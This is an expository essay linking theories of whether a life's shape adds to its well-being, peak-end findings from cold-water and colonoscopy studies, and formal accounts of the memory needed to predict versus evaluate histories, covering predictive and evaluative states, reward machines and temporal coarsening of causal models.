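The goals can include those a person adopts only later, so a miserable first job can gain value by preparing someone for a second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rain contributes 0.5 towards a harvest worth 10. For a farmer who worked skilfully all year and has a desert score of 0.8, the rain is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4. For a neighbour who used little skill or effort and has a score of 0.1, it is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5. Kauppinen gives no method for measuring the three factors and calls the formula a heuristic.

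In the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good*, Connie Rosati doubts that "narrative" adds anything here. If a pianist's success gives meaning to her years of practice, that is only because she achieved something valuable through sustained effort, which existing theories of well-being already count. Rosati thinks stories matter mainly for their effects on the people who tell them, such as helping someone recover a sense of direction after a failure.

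Her objection would change the name of the term in V more than its inputs. Whether V rewards achievement or narrative, applying it requires knowing what the pianist was aiming at and whether the practice helped. If V depends on the story the pianist tells herself, it also requires her own account, which may not match the facts. The spouse in Velleman's example, for instance, regards the early years as the foundation of the happy ones and could be wrong about that.

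### The case for adding up

Some additivists try to explain away the preference for rising lives. Fred Feldman suggests that people imagine the person taking extra pleasure in watching things improve, even though the example excludes it. Or they may admire the shape of the life as they would admire a well-made novel, but that shape doesn't benefit the person living it.

A stronger defence of adding up momentary values drops the assumption that a moment's value depends on that moment alone. Dorsey imagines someone who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, a major award in American college football. That moment would surely be better for a player who had worked for years to win. If so, its relation to those years affects how well the player's life is going at that moment, and a sum of momentary values will include that effect. Dorsey argues that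 such a sum ranks lives exactly as Velleman's view does, so the importance of a life's shape doesn't refute adding up.

In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, James Brown (not the Brown who wrote *Consequentialize This*) replies that the combination is consistent but implausible. If relations can affect a life only through its moments, later events must be able to change how good earlier moments were. Suppose the athlete is so insufferable at an anniversary party a year later that he loses all his friends. The moment he received the trophy might then turn out to have been much less good for him than it seemed. So nobody could be sure how well he was doing at any moment until his life was over.

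James Brown also points out that the argument started from two lives with equal momentary sums. If those sums already include the relations, an additivist has to call the lives equally good. If they don't, the lives' sums are unequal once the relations are included, and that difference explains why one life is better.

In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman (2022) make each moment's value depend only on facts that hold at that moment, so later events can't change the value of earlier moments. They divide this value into a discrete part, such as present pleasure, a retrospective part that depends on what has happened so far, and an expectational part that depends on what the person expects or could expect. Suppose an actor wins an award after 25 years in obscurity. When he wins, it is true of him that he toiled for 25 years, and this makes the award worth more to him at that moment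 without making the toil itself any better.

Hersch and Weltman respond to the example of the rising and falling lives by denying that anyone can reverse the slope of a life and keep its total well-being the same. If success after a hard childhood is worth more at the time than the same success without one, the rising life has a larger total. Velleman also objects that adding up well-being would turn a happy childhood into credit in the bank, so that a biographer could call a teenager "fifteen years to the good". Hersch and Weltman reply that anyone who thinks childhood doesn't count towards the total has to explain why people work so hard to give their children good childhoods.

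The drawback of their view is that actual outcomes may not count when a person doesn't live to see them. In another of Dorsey's cases, a physicist called Albert dies a year before finishing his life's work, and his student Joan completes it for his sake. Unless well-being can continue after death, which Hersch and Weltman leave open, they can count the completion only as far as Albert could have expected it. So if a freak accident had stopped Joan, his life would have been no worse. They accept this, and compare effort to an investment, which people price by its expected return. Someone who thinks the accident would have been bad for Albert needs a different V.

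If a moment's value may depend on the whole history, every V is a sum, because one can give the last moment the value V(h) and every other moment 0. Restricting each moment's value to depend only on its own past hardly helps, since by the last moment the whole history is in the past. So additivism, like the claim that an agent maximises some function of histories, has content only if something limits in advance which values moments can have. A hedonist who counts only present pleasure limits them severely. Hersch and Weltman intend their framework to fit many theories of well-being, and leave the limits to those theories.

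### What each score needs from the record

Suppose Velleman's marriages last for four five-year periods, each scored from 0 to 10 on its own, and add a third life in which the good years come first. Using arbitrary weights, let the slope term be half the difference between the last score and the first, and the redemption term be 2 points for each bad period that helped bring about a later good one.

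| Life | Levels | Sum | Sum plus slope term | Sum plus redemption term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels that lead to a happy marriage | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 20 | 23 | 24 |
| Quarrels, divorce, a happy second marriage | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Happy years, then quarrels | 8, 8, 2, 2 | 20 | 17 | 20 |

The sum needs only a running total. The slope term also needs the first level and the latest one. Adding up every rise and fall would give the same information, because the levels in between cancel out:

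(w_2 − w_1) + (w_3 − w_2) + (w_4 − w_3) = w_4 − w_1.

If losses count for more than gains of the same size, the two no longer cancel, so the record must also include a running total of the losses.

None of this helps with redemption, because both marriages have the same levels in the same order, and even a complete, dated list of levels gives them the same score. The record has to include whether the quarrels helped bring about the later happiness, which is a causal fact that must come from a causal model or somebody's judgement. A note that the couple divorced isn't a reliable substitute, since people may learn from a first marriage and do better in a second. The entry for the quarrels also has to stay open while they are still going on, because their effect on later happiness isn't yet settled.

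If a moment's value can depend on its relation to other moments, the total is a plain sum again, with no separate term for the relation. With scores that reflect later events, as Dorsey's view allows, the redeemed marriage might get 4, 4, 8, 8. With scores that reflect earlier events, as Hersch and Weltman prefer, it might get 2, 2, 10, 10. Both total 24, and the written-off marriage stays at 20. But whoever assigns the scores still needs the information that the separate term required. Assigning the 4s requires knowing how the marriage turned out, and assigning the 10s requires knowing what the quarrels contributed to it.

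The two methods need information about the past at different times. Someone can enter the 10s as the years go by and never revise them, provided a record of the quarrels has survived. The 4s correct old entries, so the record must keep those entries, or at least a count of the bad periods that later events might still redeem.

A fixed bonus is also weaker than what Velleman had in mind. He suggests that no amount of extra happiness could make up for some turns in a life's story. To reflect this, V might rank the stories first and use the totals only to break ties.

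### How people rate an experience when it is over

Psychologists have studied whether people's overall judgments of an experience behave like a sum of its moments. In the best-known experiment, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and then continued for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which most of the students still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand went first. They then told the students there would be a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

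Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, although the short one involved less total pain. During both trials they had used a dial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds, the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it then fell by 2.65 during the extra half-minute. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Among the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, 5 did. Asking for continuous reports might have drawn attention to the ending, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

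The pattern fits the peak-end rule, under which a person's overall judgment of an episode follows the average of its most intense moment and its last one. It also shows duration neglect, meaning that the episode's length has little effect on that judgment. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people read discomfort ratings that a stranger had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has the larger sum, 19 against 15, but its peak and end average 6 instead of 8.

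Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found something similar in hospital patients having colonoscopies. The patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds, then judged the whole procedure straight afterwards and again a month later. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on the judgements, while discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted them well. Overall judgements by the attending doctors and nurses followed the same pattern.

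Later research largely supports these findings. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's summaries of an experience and its peak and end. Duration had essentially no effect. The trend mattered less than the peak and end, so these results are better evidence that people care about endings than that they care about trends. However, the plain average of all the moments predicted summaries about as well as the peak and end did.

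The peak-end rule is hard to test in daily life because people with a high peak usually have a high average too. In two earlier studies, peaks correlated with the average at 0.79 to 0.84 and endings at 0.60 to 0.69. Some researchers who allowed for the average found no separate effect of peaks or endings, though many of their samples were small. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people, who rated their well-being several times a day for about four weeks and then looked back. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced the later judgements, but the strength of this effect depended on the wording of the question. The best and last weeks also had more influence than single moments.

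### Mistakes or values

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer trial a mistake. It violates a rule they find compelling, that extra pain at the end can only make an episode worse. The students mentioned no advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". On average, the students also rated the long trial as less cold at its most extreme moment, which was false. The researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the water, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

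Faulty memory can't be the whole explanation. Six students thought the long trial was the shorter one and nine reported no difference, but the other 17 knew it had lasted longer. The students' judgements of duration correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16). The people who compared strangers' ratings could see the numbers and still preferred the series with more discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues therefore attribute the preference to attention, since people often know how long something lasted but don't use the information.

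On the other reading, a summary reflects what people value about an episode as a whole, which need not be the total of its moments. Velleman holds that a person has an interest in being well off at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life, which no sum of moments can replace. Duration neglect also looks less foolish when applied to a whole life. If every moment barely worth living adds some fixed positive amount, a long enough life of such moments must outscore a short and excellent one. Owen King counts this as an objection to adding up moments. Hersch and Weltman reply that one can give the excellent moments much higher scores. That works against a dull life of any particular length, but a still longer dull life will outscore the excellent one.

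This second reading gives little support to the students' choice in the cold-water experiment. Thirty seconds of milder pain don't redeem anything or complete a project, and on Dorsey's view the order of bare sensations doesn't matter in itself. Someone who believes in narrative value can therefore agree with the psychologists that the students chose badly and still prefer the redeemed marriage. The experiments are weak evidence about whole lives, where the ending may determine whether years of effort succeeded.

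A rating given at the end of an episode doesn't settle what V should be. To find out whether endings matter to its patients, a hospital could show each of them complete records of two procedures, point out that the longer one contains all the pain of the shorter one and some more, and ask which they prefer. If a patient still chooses the longer procedure for its gentler ending, her V needs a term for the ending. If she switches to the shorter one, her V is closer to a sum of her pain over time, and the hospital will need readings taken during the procedure, because it can't recover the total from her rating afterwards.

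## What must be remembered to predict, and what to evaluate

How much of the past a record must contain depends on what it is used for. A hospital may need only a patient's condition this evening to forecast how she will feel tomorrow, but it needs readings from her whole procedure to add up the pain she felt during it.

A past, h, is the part of a history that has already happened, and a continuation, x, is whatever comes after it. Together they make the history hx.

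### Predictive states

Two pasts belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) call these states causal states in *Computational Mechanics*. One way to find them is to group the pasts that give the same distribution for the next observation, then split any group whose members give different distributions for the next two, then the next three, and so on. The predictive states are the groups that remain in the limit.

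The memory this requires has a standard measure, the statistical complexity. If the process spends a share pᵢ of its time in state i, then

C = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the current state. Barnett and Crutchfield (2018), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, calculate it for several simple processes that produce 0s and 1s.

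| Process | Predictive states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses of a biased coin | One | 0 bits |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | Two: the last symbol was 0, or it was 1 | 1 bit |
| After a 1, either symbol with equal chance; after a 0, always a 1 | The same two, occupied 1/3 and 2/3 of the time | 0.918 bits |

The coin is hard to predict, but a forecaster needs no memory because past flips don't help. In the last process, the past and the future share only about 0.25 bits of information, yet a forecaster has to store 0.918 bits to use it.

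Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the predictive state is a minimal sufficient statistic for forecasting. It is sufficient because someone who knows only the current predictive state can forecast as well as someone who knows the entire past. It is minimal because it can be worked out from any other summary that forecasts equally well. If a summary groups pasts from two predictive states, its forecast is a mixture of two different distributions, and a mixture is more uncertain than its components are on average. An equally good summary must therefore keep the predictive states apart. The minimal sufficient statistic is also unique, apart from pasts that have probability zero.

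The proofs assume that the observations are discrete, that their probabilities don't change over time, and that the modeller knows those probabilities exactly. They also concern forecasts of every length. Someone who needs to predict only the next ten steps may be able to merge pasts that lead to different forecasts for the eleventh.

### Evaluative states

The parallel rule for values replaces forecasts with V. Two pasts h and h′ belong to the same evaluative state, q, if

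V(hx) = V(h′x) for every possible continuation x,

including the empty one, in which nothing more happens. Probabilities play no part in this definition. Automata theory uses the same construction to find the smallest machine that can recognise a pattern.

A record-keeper can update the evaluative state q from its old value and the latest event, then discard the event. If h and h′ share a state and the same event e follows both, the longer pasts he and h′e also share a state, because e followed by any continuation of he is itself a continuation of h. Two distinct evaluative states cannot be safely merged, because some continuation would give their pasts different values, which is the fibre test applied to a history still in progress.

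### Promises and deliveries

Suppose that each day, independently of other days, Ben makes Ana a promise (probability 0.2), makes a delivery (0.3), or does nothing (0.5). A second promise before he delivers only repeats the first, and a delivery when he owes nothing is a gift. Let V(h) = 1 if no promise is outstanding at the end of h, and 0 otherwise.

The probabilities for tomorrow are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 whatever has happened so far. All pasts therefore belong to one predictive state, and prediction needs 0 bits of memory. V needs more:

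| Past | V if it ends now | V after "nothing" | V after "promise" | V after "deliver" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No days yet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Promise, nothing, nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Promise, deliver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows show only two patterns, and longer continuations add no others. The last promise or delivery in a continuation determines V regardless of what came before, and if the continuation contains neither, V stays as it was. So there are exactly two evaluative states, "clear" and "outstanding".

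Let p be the share of days on which a promise is outstanding. In the long run, moves into that state must balance moves out of it, so 0.2(1 − p) = 0.3p and p = 0.4. The two states are occupied 60% and 40% of the time, and their entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits.

A model can therefore forecast Ben's conduct as well as anyone could and contain no information about whether he owes Ana anything. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) note in *Taxonomy of Prediction* that retrodiction, or inferring the past from what came later, generally needs a different model from prediction. Here neither kind of model can show whether a debt exists, because the days are independent and later ones carry no information about earlier ones.

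The missing bit matters most near the end. With n days to go, the chance of finishing clear is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ if Ben is clear now, and 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ if he isn't. These chances are 80% and 30% with one day left, but both are within 0.1 percentage points of 60% with ten days left.

### Planning with both kinds of state

One partition refines another if each of its classes lies entirely inside a class of the other. In Ben's case the evaluative states refine the single predictive state, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose Ana lives on an island, the ferry sails every second day, and the record lists the sailings as well as Ben's actions. Prediction now needs 1 bit, for whether the ferry sailed today. V doesn't depend on the ferry. Each evaluative state therefore contains pasts from both predictive states and vice versa, so neither partition refines the other.

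If Ben can choose when to deliver, he can do so only on days when the ferry sails, and he has to pay the fare. Before buying a ticket, he needs to know whether the ferry is sailing and whether he owes anything. This requires the joint refinement, which groups two pasts together only if they share both a predictive state and an evaluative state. There are four combinations, and Ben has a reason to buy a ticket only when the ferry is sailing and he owes something. Under the original probabilities, with sailings independent of Ben's actions, tracking all four would take about 1.97 bits.

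The expected value of following a plan π shows what each state contributes. Write s for the predictive state and V_q(x) for the value that continuation x gives to every past in q. Then

expected value = Σₓ P(x | s, π) V_q(x).

The predictive state supplies the probabilities and the evaluative state supplies the values they multiply.

Once Ben can act, the definition of a predictive state must also change. Barnett and Crutchfield treat two pasts as equivalent only if they give the same distribution of outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Here, the inputs are Ben's actions. A model that covers every sequence can need infinitely many states. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe an agent that can either reset a hidden bit to a fair coin flip or hold it fixed, and that gets a noisy reading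 after each action. Longer holds give more readings, so the number of different probabilities for the bit grows without limit. But one controller always resets the bit after holding it once or twice, so only finitely many probabilities arise and a finite model predicts everything that happens.

That finite model would not help someone who wanted to know what ten holds in a row would reveal. A summary fitted to an agent's usual behavior may leave out distinctions that matter only under an intervention. Calling the summary a "causal state" doesn't guarantee that it keeps these distinctions, since Shalizi and Crutchfield use causation in what they call an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another.

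### Information states

The pair of a predictive and an evaluative state is always enough for planning, but it can be more than a planner needs. Ben could ignore a daily entry about the colour of the ferry's flag, even if the colours followed a complicated pattern. Control theory has a more economical idea, the information state. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider an agent that keeps a summary z of its past and updates it after each action and observation. The agent receives a reward R at each step and wants the largest expected total, with later rewards discounted. Its summary is an information state if it meets two conditions, where H is the full past and A the action:

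- It is sufficient for evaluating performance: E[R | H, A] = r(z, A). The full past gives no better estimate of the next reward than z does.
- It is sufficient for predicting itself: P(z′ | H, A) = P(z′ | z, A), where z′ is the next summary.

If both hold, the agent can plan as if z were the complete state of the world. It solves

W(z) = max over a of [ r(z, a) + γ Σ P(z′ | z, a) W(z′) ],

where γ is the discount factor and W(z) is the best expected total from z onwards. Sinha and Mahajan report the theorem that the resulting policy does as well as any policy that uses the whole past. When a summary meets the conditions only approximately, there are bounds on how much the agent loses.

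Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose Ben loses a point on each day that ends with a promise outstanding. With the original daily probabilities, his expected loss today is 0.7 points if he already owes something and 0.2 if he doesn't. The single predictive state meets the second condition because it never changes, but it fails the first because it is the same in both cases. Now suppose he loses a point exactly two days after each promise. A summary that records only whether he made a promise two days ago meets the first condition, since it gives today's loss exactly. But it fails the second, because tomorrow's summary depends on whether he made a promise yesterday, which today's summary doesn't record.

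A summary that predicts every observation also predicts itself, but a summary can predict itself without predicting every observation, which is why Ben can ignore the flag. He can also forget the points he has already lost, because they are the same whatever he does next. An evaluator who has to report the total still needs them, so strictly they belong to the evaluative state. But if the total has a threshold, for example if Ana will end the friendship after thirty late days, Ben has to keep count.

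A fixed window of recent observations and actions, a common summary that Sinha and Mahajan mention, can fail the conditions. If Ben looks only at the last five days, there is a 3% chance that nothing happened in any of them, in which case he can't tell whether he owes Ana anything.

Xu (2026), in *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, lists the requirements in more detail: the state must determine which actions are available, what the agent will observe, what loss it will incur, and how the state changes. The requirement about available actions is easy to overlook. If Ana refuses to accept a new promise until Ben has kept the old one, Ben's state must include whether he is allowed to make one.

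### Reward machines

A reward machine is a way of writing down evaluative states so that a learning algorithm can use them. It has a finite set of states, a rule that gives the next state after each event, and a rule that gives a reward for each step. A separate labelling function translates changes in the environment into events. Ben's machine has four rules:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
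|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Promise | Outstanding | −1 |
| Clear | Anything else | Clear | 0 |
| Outstanding | Deliver | Clear | +1 |
| Outstanding | Anything else | Outstanding | 0 |

If Ben starts clear with 1 point, his score after any number of days equals V. This works only without discounting. If later rewards count for less, the point he regains by delivering is worth less than the one he lost by promising, and he will be reluctant to promise anything.

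The labelling function handles the difficult cases. It has to count Ben handing over the notes as a delivery, but not the notes falling out of his coat. If it mislabels either event, no machine can correct the mistake afterwards, because the machine receives only the labels.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adds an accepting state and a rejecting state to reward machines. These states suit a promise with a deadline, which is eventually either kept or broken.

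Planning with a reward machine uses a product model, in which each state pairs an environment state with a machine state. A reward that depended on the environment's whole past now depends only on the current pair and what happens next. This makes the reward Markovian, as standard reinforcement learning algorithms require. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. When there are several rules, *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) builds a minimal automaton for each and runs them side by side. The number of combined states can grow quickly, since ten independent promises with two states each have 1,024 combinations.

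### Learning the environment and the values separately

A standard algorithm treats each pair in a product model as a separate situation. If it learns how the ferry behaves while Ben owes something, it has to learn the same timetable again for when he doesn't. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, avoid this by splitting the probabilities into two factors:

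P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(q′ | s′, q).

Here s is the environment state, q the machine state and a the action. The first factor describes the world and does not depend on q, so the algorithm can reuse what it learns about the world in every machine state. The second factor describes how the machine responds.

The QR-Max algorithm treats each action as if it led to the best possible reward until it has tried that action a set number of times. In the experiments that number was 39, and one observation was enough for each machine transition. On a grid with 100 cells, four actions and a machine with, say, five states, learning every combination of cell, machine state and action takes 100 × 5 × 4 × 39 = 78,000 observations. Learning the grid and the machine separately takes 100 × 4 × 39 + 100 × 5 = 16,100.

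Trapasso and colleagues tested the algorithm on grid worlds. In the simplest task, an agent collects a letter in one corner, returns to its starting point for a coffee, and takes both to an office. The table gives the average number of steps before each algorithm's policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max, given the machine's rules | R-Max on the product model | Q-learning with a reward machine |
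|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and coffee, 10 × 10 grid | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Office with obstacles, 12 × 9 grid | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Two coffee machines, 15 × 15 maze | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

QR-Max extends an older algorithm, R-Max, so comparing them is the best test of the split. In that comparison, the split saved 71% to 91% of the steps. In the maze, one coffee machine was worth 1,000 points and a nearer one only 1, and Q-learning spent millions of steps going to the nearer one.

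The method assumes that the agent can see the machine's current state and that q affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the agent can't see the machine's state, the problem becomes one of partial observation, which Trapasso and colleagues leave aside. If Ana is colder to Ben while he owes her something, s has to include her memory of the debt, and the record of the promise is then used for prediction as well as evaluation.

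### Values that outgrow a finite machine

Now suppose that each promise needs its own delivery, and V(h) = 1 only if Ben has kept them all. The evaluative state is the number of promises outstanding, which has no upper limit, so no finite machine can track it for histories of every length. If a machine has N states, consider the N + 1 pasts with 0, 1, 2, … , N promises outstanding. At least two of them, with i and j promises where i < j, must put the machine in the same state. After i more deliveries, no promises are outstanding in the first case and some still are in the second, but the machine gives both the same score. *Reward Machines* (2020) states the general limit that a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward only if the reward depends on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. Regular expressions describe only patterns that finite automata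 can recognise, and finite automata can't count without limit.

A process with infinitely many states can require little memory. With Ben's original probabilities, he has n promises outstanding on a share (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ of days, a distribution with an entropy of about 2.75 bits. If he promised with probability 0.3 and delivered with probability 0.2, his backlog would grow by about one promise every ten days, and the memory needed would have no fixed limit.

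Over a fixed number of steps T, there are only finitely many histories, so a finite machine is always possible and the practical question is how large it must be. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) give the machine a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. One symbol for each outstanding promise would handle Ben's backlog. A stack can also keep track of order. In one of their examples, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in, and on the way out it removes the top move when the agent makes the opposite one.

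With four directions and up to ten moves, a policy that takes the whole stack into account has to cover 1,398,101 possible stacks. But the agent needs only the top symbol to choose its next step, and that has five possibilities, counting an empty stack. In a test given by Varricchione and colleagues, the top few symbols are enough if value iteration on the full model gives the same values and the same best actions to all states that differ only further down the stack. The machine still has to keep the rest of the stack, because the agent will need those symbols later. The agent can therefore choose each step using much less information than must be stored to judge the whole route.

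Counters are an alternative to a stack. Machines with two or more counters can carry out any computation, so they can express more values than a single stack. But for some patterns that a stack handles easily, such as a string followed by its mirror image, the number of combinations of counts that any fixed set of counters needs still grows exponentially with the string's length.

Fairness over time raises the same problem. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, point out that the fairness of a series of decisions often depends on its history, and that people may need to assess it during the process as well as at the end. If two flatmates share a car and V is minus the final difference between their numbers of turns, the evaluative state is the difference so far, and its range grows with T. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*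 (2025) keeps the state within fixed bounds by giving older events less weight. If the flatmates multiply the old difference by 0.9 before adding or subtracting each new turn, it stays between −10 and 10, but a turn taken twenty days ago counts for only 12% of a new one. This changes V, and a flatmate who thinks old turns should count in full has no reason to accept the change.

### Inferring the machine

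Often nobody can write the machine down in advance. The definition of an evaluative state suggests finding it by looking for continuations that give two pasts different values. "Promise" and "deliver" need different states because, if nothing else happens, V is 0 after one and 1 after the other. The L* algorithm does this systematically. It fills in a table like the earlier one for Ben, treats pasts with identical rows as one state, and asks a teacher to confirm the resulting machine or supply a history on which it is wrong. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) adapts the method to rewards that an agent observes as it acts. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces numerical rewards with comparisons between sequences, so Ana would only have to say which of two histories she preferred.

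In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine from the probability of each action after each past, without using rewards or labels. If an agent in the same place acts differently after two pasts, those pasts must have led to different machine states. A logic solver then searches for labels and a machine that satisfy all these constraints. Shehab and colleagues prove that it's enough to examine pasts of length |S|u², where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a 16-cell grid, with four machine states, this is 256 steps.

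In practice, pasts of up to nine steps were enough to recover the patrol machine. The solver found 36 solutions, which differed only in the names of the states and labels. But those pasts produced about 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. A second version of the method chooses pairs on which the remaining candidate machines split about evenly between two answers. It needed only 292,000 pairs and about half the computing time. In 30 trials with the larger of two sample sizes, it recovered the machine 96.6% of the time by a depth of 13 steps.

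This kind of inference finds the distinctions that affect an agent's behaviour, assuming the agent acts optimally for some machine. If Ben behaves the same way whether or not he owes Ana anything, his behaviour fits a machine with one state, so finding the second state requires asking Ana.

### When prediction is enough

Separate evaluative states seem unnecessary if people's judgements are themselves events that a model can predict. Suppose Ana writes down every evening whether Ben owes her anything. If he owes something tonight, the chance that tomorrow's entry will be "owes" is 0.7, and otherwise it is 0.2. Pasts that used to share a predictive state now lead to different forecasts. The two predictive states match the evaluative states exactly, so a perfect forecaster has to remember the 0.97 bits.

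*Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009) proves a general version of this. Let U(y, z) be the utility of choosing y when the future turns out to be z. The expected utility of y after past h is Σ U(y, z) P(z | h), so two pasts with the same forecast give every choice the same expected utility. The forecast is therefore enough to choose by, and may hold more detail than the choice needs, because different forecasts can lead to the same decision. A process value, V(hx), can depend on the past directly rather than only through the forecast, and the proof covers such a value only if the predicted future includes a signal that reveals it.

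If Ana never writes anything down, no such signal exists. The events are as random as before, and improving the model's forecasts will never lead it to track the promise, however much data it has.

The reply also fails for many models if Ana judges only at the end. Suppose she judges on day 100 and a model predicts ten days ahead. On day 50 her verdict is out of range, so the model can merge "clear" with "outstanding" and lose no accuracy. By day 90 the verdict is in range, but the model has already lost the information it needs to predict it. In the daily example the damage is usually brief, because each day there is an even chance that a new promise or delivery resets Ben's status. But if Ben promised to repay €100 by Friday, nothing that happens after Friday can change whether he kept that promise, so a model that merges "kept" with "broken" loses that information for good. A model that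 predicted the whole hundred days, including the verdict, would avoid the problem, but it would have only one verdict per history to learn from.

Even a daily signal can be wrong, because the person who provides it can make mistakes. Ordinary reward machines give a fixed reward for each transition, so they can't represent Ana's entries if she sometimes makes random mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* extends them to noisy rewards. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle, because a model can predict them perfectly. If Ana writes "repaid" whenever she has her €100 back, a model that predicts her entries will treat the banknotes she found on the stairs as a kept promise.

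## Coarsening a causal model in time without getting its interventions wrong

A modeller can coarsen a causal model in time by keeping every k-th step, averaging over windows, keeping only the level at which the system settles, or dropping the time index and recording only which quantities affect which. Each method gets some interventions right and others wrong, and a system with two variables is enough to show how.

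Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, study two quantities that change from day to day:

X(t+1) = αX(t) + noise

Y(t+1) = βX(t) + γY(t) + noise

The noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of each other and across days. X affects Y a day later, and Y never affects X. Suppose X is how far the takings at Ben's market stall are above their average, and Y is how far his savings are above their usual level, both in euros. With α = γ = 0.5 and β = 1, half of any surplus in takings carries over to the next day, the whole surplus goes into his savings, and he spends half of any surplus savings each day.

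| Intervention on Ben's takings | Effect on his expected savings |
|---|---|
| €10 above average on one day, then no interference | +€10 the next day, then +€10, +€7.50, +€5, fading to nothing |
| €10 above average every day | +€20 |
| €10 above and €10 below average on alternate days | A swing between +€6.67 and −€6.67, with savings low when takings are high |

People use "the effect of X on Y" for more than one of these. In *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (2022), it means β, the next-day effect of changing X on one day, which is €1 per euro here. In work on equilibria, it usually means the effect of permanently holding X at a new level, which is €2 per euro.

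### One timeless equation

Janzing and colleagues asked whether a model with no time index, Y = aX + noise, could match both Ben's daily records and the effect of holding his takings at a fixed level. The records require a to be the regression slope of savings on the same day's takings:

αβ / (1 − αγ) = 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3.

Holding takings at x forever shifts expected savings by βx / (1 − γ) = 2x, but a cannot equal both 2/3 and 2.

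To see where the gap comes from, substitute the equation for Y into itself repeatedly:

Y(t) = βX(t−1) + βγX(t−2) + βγ²X(t−3) + … + noise.

If takings are €10 above average every day, the sum is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. But someone who only observes that takings are €10 above average today should guess that they were €5 above yesterday and €2.50 above the day before, which makes the sum 5 + 1.25 + 0.31 + … = 6.67. Today's takings haven't affected the savings yet, and they predict the savings only because they resemble earlier takings.

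The same expansion contains the remedy. Define a new variable

M(t) = X(t−1) + 0.5X(t−2) + 0.25X(t−3) + …

Then Y(t) = M(t) + noise, where the noise comes only from the savings equation and is independent of M. The slope is 1 whether someone observes M or sets it. Holding takings at x makes M equal to 2x, which gives the right answer. So the pair M and Y is an exact transformation of the daily model, provided that each intervention fixes the whole sequence of takings. The sequence affects today's savings only through M. For example, M is 20 if Ben took €10 extra every day, and also if his only extra taking was €20 yesterday or €40 two days ago.

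Ben can also update M without keeping the old takings, because M(t+1) = X(t) + 0.5M(t). But the weights on the takings depend on which summary of Y he wants to explain. For the total of today's and yesterday's savings, the weights are 1, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on, starting with yesterday's takings and going back a day at a time.

An intervention on a single day doesn't correspond to setting M. If somebody fixes Tuesday's takings and leaves the other days alone, M's distribution changes, but its value still depends on luck on those days.

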